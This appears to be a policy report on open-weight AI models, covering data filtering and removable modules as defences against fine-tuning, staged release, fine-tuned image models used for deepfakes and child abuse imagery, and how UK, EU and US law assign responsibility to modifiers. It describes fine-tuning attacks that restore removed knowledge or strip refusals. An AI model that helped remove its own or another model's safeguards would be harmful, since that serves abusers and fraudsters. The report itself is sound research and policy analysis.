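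The test of whether an attacker could restore the knowledge was also much easier to pass than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this represents a limited attacker and that more data would probably restore some of the knowledge.

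The cybersecurity result needs particular caution because the researchers did not test whether deleting the module made the model worse at breaking into computers. The module was trained on academic papers about cybersecurity, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted similar papers. The general part was trained on large amounts of ordinary code, so it may have kept much of what an attacker needs.

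### What has been shown at frontier scale

Nobody has publicly shown that either filtering or modules would protect one of the most capable models against determined fine-tuning. The largest modular model had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

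| Study | Model size (parameters) | What the developers left out | Attempt to restore it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | 117 billion | Some hazardous content, and about half of several biology datasets | Further training with web browsing | No clear effect of halving the biology data |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on biology relevant to weapons | Up to 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
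| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Up to four subjects, in removable modules | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | About as resistant as filtering |

As Roland and colleagues moved from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the models without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning recovered less. But in their July 2026 post on the research, they add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker. A very large model with virology removed might know more virology than a small model trained on everything.

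The gpt-oss study is the closest thing to a test of data filtering on a large commercial model, and its result was disappointing. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and used only about half as much text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology.

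This is only weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving the amount of text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter may determine whether it works, but developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the effect. Google DeepMind and Meta have also reported filtering harmful content, but not in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

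### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages instead of keeping it closed or publishing the weights on the first day. It could start with tests like OpenAI's, then offer the model through an API, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Next it could give the weights to a few research groups under contract, and publish them only if nothing alarming had turned up. Every step before the last is at least partly reversible. Casper and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both recommend some form of staged release.

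Each stage would reveal different problems. API customers might find an unexpected way to get dangerous answers within days. Their use would reveal little about how the model behaves after fine-tuning, unless the developer also let them fine-tune the model on its servers. Outside researchers with the weights could fine-tune the model themselves and repeat tests that the developer had an interest in passing. A few weeks of access might not be enough, however, since OpenAI's own study required specialist data and a large computing budget.

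Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. A model that could give a novice little help with weapons might have its weights published immediately, while a more dangerous one would stay behind an API until its developer showed that its safeguards survived fine-tuning. Such a rule needs thresholds that outsiders can inspect. Otherwise a developer under commercial pressure could decide after seeing the results that they were good enough, and METR's experience with OpenAI shows how hard this would be to detect.

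The most obvious objection to these measures is that one developer's restraint achieves little if others release models without them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker who finds that one model lacks virology knowledge can download another that has it. Careful developers may also lose customers to less careful ones, which would leave more people using models with weaker safeguards.

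The objection is weaker the further ahead the developer is. If several open models are already as capable, holding back another one prevents very little. If the developer's model is six months ahead of every other open model, waiting keeps that capability from attackers for up to six months. Publishing early would also help rivals catch up, because they could study the weights and build on them. However, the leading open-weight developer also has the most attention and business to gain by publishing.

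Developers facing competition can keep filtering training data more easily than they can keep a model unreleased, at least in biology. A company that leaves dangerous virology out of its training data can still publish a model that writes, codes and translates as well as its rivals' models, so few customers would have a reason to switch. If most leading developers did this, an attacker would have to use an older or weaker model. But one capable model released without filtering would undo much of the benefit, which is why Amodei argues that safety testing would have to be global and include China.

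## Image models fine-tuned for sexual abuse material, and the role of hosting sites and criminal law

People fine-tune open-weight image generators to make sexual pictures of real adults and children, then share the modified models with others. This harm has already happened, and researchers have counted some of it, whereas the danger from fine-tuned models in biology is still largely a forecast. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

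The original developer cannot control these copies, but the sites that distribute modified models and the authorities that enforce criminal law still have some influence over them.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. According to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes these videos, they account for all of the growth, and the number of still images fell by about a third. The analysts placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. The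 IWF later announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The victims are often real. Some modifiers train models on photographs of real abuse, which the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes as directly re-victimising the survivors. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the illegal AI images the IWF assessed in 2025. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cites an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, that linked to models of 128 named victims. It adds that offenders sell such models to one another at a significant profit.

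These figures count images, and one model can produce any number of them, so they don't show how many models exist or which ones people used. They also depend on how hard the analysts look and how well they can recognise synthetic material. Analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they already know the victim, which suggests that they miss some. AI material is still a small part of what the IWF deals with.

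Children's own reports have also risen. In the first half of 2026, British children reported 420 suspected fakes of themselves through a removal service, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports are less precise evidence, because some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

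### Counting the models

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models intended to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. The researchers searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a model-sharing site popular with users of image generators.

On Civitai, uploaders can tag a model as depicting a celebrity. A study found 34,439 models with this tag, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. By the end of that period, uploads had grown to almost 2,400 a month. Not all of the people depicted were celebrities. Over 1,000 of the models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers.

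Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 models by hand, using each model's name and description. All were based on two popular families of open image models. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. The study's abstract applies this percentage to all of the nearly 35,000 models, although it comes from the smaller, hand-labelled set. The larger set probably has a similar balance, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women and one depicted a man.

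| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models labelled by hand | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Models of identifiable people | 1,884 (18 per cent) | 197 (4 per cent) |
| Downloads of those models | About 1.48 million in total | About 78,000 a month |

The researchers left out rarely used models and, on Civitai, looked at only one type of fine-tuned model, so these percentages do not describe either site as a whole. They do show how quickly people adopted a better base model. One of the two families appeared in August 2024, and by December, 44 per cent of the new fine-tuned versions of it that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai depicted real people.

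It is less clear how many of these models people used for sexual images. About 15 per cent of the 34,439 had a tag that suggested this use, and well under 1 per cent had an explicit one. The tags probably understate the intention, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. But someone could also use a model of a film star for satire or fan art. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. Their study is strong evidence about the supply of deepfake models but weaker evidence about how people used them. It also missed models that circulate in private groups.

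### What hosting sites can remove

A hosting site can delete a model, hide it from search, restrict who may download it or ban the person who uploaded it. Bans could be effective because uploading was concentrated. Of the 2,804 people who had posted a tagged model on Civitai, half had posted just one. The other half had posted 96 per cent of the models, an average of 23 each, and one user had posted 975. A banned user can open another account, but rebuilding a collection of that size takes time.

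The two sites had different rules in December 2024. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined there, so nearly all of the 197 models probably broke the rule. The models were still online, which suggests that the site mostly waited for complaints before enforcing it.

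Civitai prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but applied the rule only to pictures on its own pages. An uploader could comply by advertising a model of a real woman with innocent pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could then use it to make sexual ones. The rule therefore gave the woman depicted almost no protection.

Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, though they searched by names, descriptions and tags, so they could have missed a disguised one. Still, the contrast with the thousands of models of adult women suggests that a site can keep a category of model largely out of public view if it tries. The models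 of 128 victims were instead advertised on an anonymous page that people had to know how to find.

In May 2025 Civitai stopped hosting models of real people under pressure from payment companies, which have influence because a site that sells anything online needs to take cards. Civitai sold a currency called Buzz, at $5 for 5,000 units, which users could spend on tips for uploaders. Tips on deepfake models totaled only about $1,500, or about four cents per model, so few uploaders can have posted them for the tips. Losing card payments would have hurt the site far more than the uploaders.

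Payment pressure is limited mainly because uploaders who don't need the money can move to another site. Some of the removed models reappeared on Hugging Face, even though its rules already prohibited them. Payment companies also have little influence over people who sell abuse models anonymously, since those sellers can avoid cards. And because payment companies act in their own business interests, they can make a site drop lawful material as easily as harmful material, without the hearing a court would give.

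### Why the same rules do not fit modified text models

A moderator can often judge an image model from its page. If the page names a living woman and gives no evidence of her consent, the model breaks a rule like Hugging Face's, regardless of how people use it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require this evidence before hosting such a model.

A text model without refusals does not represent anyone, so there is nobody to ask for consent. Its uploader may advertise only that it answers every question, which a security tester, a novelist and a fraudster might all want. Hugging Face lets users search openly for thousands of these models, so it evidently does not consider missing refusals enough reason to remove a model.

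Short of removing such a model, the site could leave it out of search results or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. Either step would deter casual users and create a record, but would do little about existing copies. Removal makes more sense for the minority of text models whose makers advertise them for fraud or hacking. Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, would take over these decisions.

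### Punishing pictures, uses and models

British law already applies to AI-generated sexual images of children. The Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making or sharing an indecent photograph of a child, and Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Act therefore covers realistic AI images even if no real child appears in them. A separate law covers possession, and a third covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs. Daniel Jackson, a lawyer quoted in the article, sees a grey area between pseudo-photographs and these non-photographic images, since AI pictures can be very realistic and still recognisably artificial. This grey area affects which charge a prosecutor brings more than whether the picture is legal.

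Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, models fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse images were not themselves illegal, so a person found with such a model but no images had committed no offence by possessing it. Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" these images, or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

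Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or supplying generators of fake intimate images, including images of adults, but not possessing the generators. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

| What the law punishes | British offence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An output | Making, sharing or possessing abuse images of children | In force |
| A use | Creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult | In force since 6 February 2026 |
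| Making or supplying a model | Section 99, generators of fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, supplying or possessing a model | Section 72, generators of child sexual abuse images | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offence of creating or requesting an image. The offence applies however the person made the image, but someone has to discover that they made it. An offence based on the model lets police act earlier, but requires proof of what the model is for.

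The two new offences handle that problem differently. Under section 99, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for use as a generator of intimate images. The tags and descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues collected would be obvious evidence. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. Section 72 has neither this test nor this defence, so a court would have to work out the model's purpose from the words "made or adapted for use". The government's factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse material and will not criminalise AI developers. That fits the wording, because a general image model is not made for producing abuse material, even if someone can use it to do so.

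Under both sections, a hosting site does not commit the offence by storing a user's model if it did not know what the model was and promptly removed it, or disabled access, on finding out. The sections therefore give sites a strong reason to act on complaints, but no reason to search for such models themselves. The offences also extend to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but an anonymous foreign uploader would be much harder to reach.

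Testing whether a model can produce abuse material has been legally awkward, because a developer whose test succeeded would have created an illegal image. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these models for purposes such as testing. The IWF welcomed this, but also wants the government to make companies test models before release. Such tests would cover the base models, but not the versions that others make from them.

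An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The Act's existing bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and companies that break them risk large fines. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. If the new bans work the same way, they will put pressure on companies that offer such tools, but national criminal law will still have to deal with people who keep a model at home.

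### Evidence of enforcement

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect only on a day that a minister sets by regulations, and it cannot lead to convictions before then. The version of the Act published on 25 August 2026 still marked it as prospective. The section 99 offence had already been in force for three and a half months when the Home Office published guidance for police on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October 2026.

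Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency told the IWF that British police were arresting nearly 1,000 offenders a month for online child sexual abuse. Her figure covers all such abuse, most of which may not involve AI, so it does not measure enforcement against models. But the number of arrests suggests that the new offence might be most useful when officers search a suspect's computer for images and also find a model. They could then bring a charge even if the suspect had deleted the images.

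### Could the same kind of offence cover text models?

Section 72 mostly could not cover text models, because it defines the crime by images. It might apply to a text model adapted to write instructions for an image generator, since that would facilitate the creation of images, but not to one that produces only abusive stories. The same Act widens an older offence of possessing any item that "contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually" to cover guidance on making AI abuse images. A prosecutor could try to argue that a text model trained to give such guidance contains it, though a file of weights holds no readable text.

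Parliament could create a new offence for text models made for other crimes, but Britain already has laws that come close. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article for use in fraud, or to supply one knowing that it is designed for fraud, and it counts programs and electronic data as articles. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence for hacking tools. A prosecutor might not need a new law to charge someone who fine-tuned a model on scam messages and sold it to fraudsters.

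A purpose test would miss most modified text models, including many that criminals use, because they simply refuse nothing. A reasonable person looking at such a model's page could not say it was made for fraud, since people also want it for lawful work. CopyCop's operators probably used a general uncensored model, which nobody could have identified in advance as a propaganda tool.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold and punish the supply of any model capable of helping with a serious crime. That would cover the general uncensored models, but also GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in. A defence for developers who took reasonable steps would not distinguish well between the two kinds of model. Developers lose control of their models on release, so a careful developer might have little more to show a court than a careless one.

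An offence of possessing a text model would be even harder to justify. A model built to produce abuse images of children has almost no lawful use outside testing and law enforcement, so requiring its owner to explain why they have it is fairly safe. But thousands of security staff and researchers could have good reasons to hold a text model that answers every question. An offence covering text models should therefore require proof that the person intended to use the model for a crime. Police would then usually need evidence such as messages, payments or victims, which would often let them charge the person with the crime itself.

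## The EU AI Act and American state laws on who answers for a fine-tuned model

Britain's new offences punish people who make models for abuse. Most people who fine-tune a model have a lawful purpose, but their models can still mislead a customer, reject a job applicant unfairly or answer a question the original would have refused. The European Union's AI Act specifies in advance who must document, test and label such a model. California and New York wrote their laws for the largest developers, so almost nobody who modifies a model has duties under them.

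### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The AI Act has separate rules for models and the products that contain them. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes an open-weight model, a Dutch software company fine-tunes it into an assistant that ranks job applications, and a hospital uses the assistant to decide whom to interview. The Chinese developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. The Dutch company is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is a deployer. One company can have several roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own model through ChatGPT.

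The model provider's duties are mainly to provide information. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Dutch company would have heavier duties, because the Act classes recruitment as high-risk. It would have to manage the system's risks and make human oversight possible, and the hospital would have to assign competent people to that oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

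Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a company uploads its model to a sharing site, the company is the provider, not the site. This applies even if the company is based outside the EU or gives the model away, provided it acts in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist with no business interest in the upload may therefore have no duties as a model provider, however much they modify the model.

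A company can also become a model provider without modifying anything. If the original developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm that overlooked the exclusion would be responsible for documenting a model whose training it knew little about.

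### The open-source exemption and its limit

Providers of open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data or how the provider handled copyright.

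To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. This seems to rule out Meta's Llama licence, which sets that limit at 700 million users.

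The guidelines are less clear about usage policies. One paragraph allows almost no restrictions on use, while a later one accepts proportionate, safety-oriented terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could probably ban weapons work and keep the exemption, so avoiding the extra paperwork is a weaker reason to choose an unrestricted licence than it first appears.

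The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The provider must then produce all the documentation, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties apply whether or not the provider publishes the weights.

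### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

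A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the size of the smallest model in Meta's first Llama 3 release, this gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If the Dutch company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of recruitment data, it uses

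6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is 50,000 times below the threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about three hours and twenty minutes for the whole job. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and only the ratio of tokens matters.

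If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because 10^23 is roughly the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. In the example, the fallback is about a seventh of the real threshold, but the Dutch company would still be nearly 7,000 times below the fallback. A modifier close to the threshold has a reason to find out how much compute the original developer used.

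The wording of the one-third rule dates from 18 July 2025, and the European Commission does not appear to have changed it since. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same compute threshold. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act, but the one-third rule exists only in the guidelines. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on models, is preparing further guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. These guidelines concern high-risk systems, however.

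The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The FAQ presents the one-third compute threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, while the guidelines call it indicative and require case-by-case assessment. Under the guidelines' wording, the Commission could in principle pursue someone who used very little compute to make a model much more dangerous, though it has given no sign that it intends to.

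### Whether compute measures the change in risk

Compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety, since a few dozen training examples can undo a model's current safeguards. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a hundred examples of 500 tokens each would use one hundred-millionth of the threshold compute. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power.

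| Modification | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Distance below one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred short examples, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10^15 | 100 million times |
| The recruitment assistant, same model | 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | 50,000 times |
| Longest attempt to restore biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 | 600 times |
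| Continued training, 8-billion-parameter model | 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | At the threshold |

By the same formula, the original *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model. Someone could put dangerous knowledge back into such a model and publish it, and neither they nor the original developer would have any duties as a model provider.

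Distillation is also a difficulty, because the guidelines let a developer leave out the parent model's training compute when estimating its own model's cumulative compute. A small company can therefore give its model skills that were expensive for someone else to develop, and count only its own training run. Blending models takes almost no compute, but the guidelines count all the compute behind the blended weights towards the new model's total. It is unclear whether the one-third rule counts compute the same way. If it does, a company could become a provider just by blending two models.

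The Commission has a reasonable case for sparing small modifiers. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to research that Gomes cites, and most modified versions are probably harmless. If every modifier had to prepare documents for the AI Office, law firms and universities would bear the cost, and the office would have to find the few dangerous models among many routine filings. A company can also estimate compute before it starts modifying a model, whereas a change in risk may be hard to measure even afterwards.

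The threshold is relative for a similar reason. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to people who modify large models but not to those who make equally extensive changes to small ones.

The strictest rule would make everyone who removes refusals from a small model its provider. This would produce some useful records but probably prevent very little harm. Many of the people who cause concern, such as the anonymous makers of fraud models, would ignore it. And for models without systemic risk, a provider's duties cover documentation and copyright, so they wouldn't require anyone to make the model safer.

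The gap is more serious for models with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes the provider of one must notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks. A company that removes such a model's safeguards by training it on a few dozen examples avoids these duties because it stays below the compute threshold, even though it may greatly increase the risk. A better test would keep the threshold and also cover anyone who publishes a version of such a model after deliberately weakening its safeguards. This condition would be simple to state, and modifiers often advertise the change themselves, but it would do little about anonymous uploaders outside Europe.

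The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as forward-looking. The criterion will matter more if companies spend more on training after they download a model. Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, is the kind of company that might eventually meet it, and Cursor could afford to comply.

### What a small fine-tuner still owes

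A company below the one-third threshold can still have duties for the product it makes. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that builds a model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand, which makes the company the provider of an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, such a company has had to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine. It must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's bans apply too, including, from December 2026, the ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

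Changing a system's purpose can bring further duties. According to *Article 25*, the European Commission's summary of that part of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital bought a general writing assistant and adapted it to rank applicants, it could become the provider regardless of how much compute it used.

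A company's description of its product can have the same effect. Mayer Brown reports that under draft Commission guidance, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses will be treated as intending them. A fine-tuner that advertises a model as good for everything may take on duties it could have avoided by being more specific.

The rules cover the documentation that should accompany a modified model less well. Below the threshold, the fine-tuner isn't a model provider, and the original developer may never learn of the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model's compliance in that case. A third company that builds on the Dutch version could receive accurate documents about the original model but none about the fine-tuning, which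 may have weakened the model's refusals.

The answer may differ when a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's own servers, because the guidelines treat control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified it. If the customer uses OpenAI's service, for example, OpenAI might count as the modifier. The duties would then fall on the company that can still filter, monitor and withdraw the model.

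### What the original developer must foresee

The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change that risk, so the modifier should take over responsibility. This implies that the original developer should account for smaller modifications, though the guidelines don't state this as an explicit duty.

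The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should build safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and consider how they will release the model. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open-weight models, the Code directs developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

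OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a good example of what this could involve. Removing refusals is a predictable modification, so the company could test it in advance without having to predict what any particular person would do.

The Act also requires providers to manage systemic risk throughout the model's life, which the developer of an open-weight model can hardly do after release. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. A recall might lead companies to stop offering an open-weight model, but it would not remove private copies.

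Small models mostly fall outside this system. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with about a fourteenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, neither its developer nor the modifier has to test how it behaves after fine-tuning.

### Liability for injury and damage

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof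 excessively difficult.

Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't already define a substantial modification, the Directive applies its own test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard or increase the risk. The test has no compute threshold, so fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could qualify.

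A company might fine-tune a general model into a health adviser that no longer tells people with chest pain to see a doctor. A patient harmed by following its advice could sue the company, even though the company had used far too little compute to become a model provider under the AI Act. The company would have a defence if the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification had not affected. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the company might struggle to prove this.

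It might also have to pay the damages alone. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may lack the indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses) that many hosted services include. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a victim may have no claim against a volunteer who published the model. The exemption doesn't protect a company that builds the volunteer's model into a commercial product.

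A hospital that merely uses the Dutch company's assistant is not its manufacturer, so Gomes is too broad in describing deployers of modified models as bearing product liability. The Directive compensates individuals only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone who sends money to a criminal after reading a phishing email has suffered a purely financial loss and would need another legal basis for a claim. A job applicant who was unfairly rejected would have to rely on discrimination law.

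### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers Llama 3 but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025.

The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with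 the office.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had only modified someone else's model.

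The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with its provider. This might help a fine-tuner that received inadequate documentation. Complaints about the fine-tuner's own product would usually go to national authorities, which supervise most systems whose provider did not also make the underlying model. Someone harmed by the Dutch company's assistant would probably start with a Dutch authority, and the AI Office would deal with the Chinese developer.

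### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.

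The law counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, but a "frontier developer" is only someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves. The Dutch company's fine-tuning took about one 20-millionth of that, so the company would have no duties under SB 53 even if the original model were well above the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, it closely follows California's law, focusing on developers with revenue over $500 million and models above 10^26 FLOP. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. That would have addressed one way of acquiring expensive capabilities cheaply, but most fine-tuners would have remained far below the threshold.

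Under Illinois's SB 315, as under any state law of this kind, a fine-tuner's position depends on whether the threshold counts only the compute it used itself or also the compute used to train the model it downloaded. If only its own compute counts, a company that fine-tunes on 100 million tokens would fall far below any threshold near 10^26 operations. If the original training counts too, the same company could be covered if it fine-tuned a large enough model, unless a revenue test excluded it.

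| Law | Main compute threshold | When a modifier has a developer's duties | Company fine-tuning on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Above one third of the original compute | Not a model provider, but may have duties for its product |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | If it used that much compute itself | Not covered |
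| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | If it is itself a large frontier developer | Not covered |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Not covered, but the original developer had duties for the result |

### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

SB 53 regulates what large developers disclose and how they manage their own models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have made them responsible for what other people did to those models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

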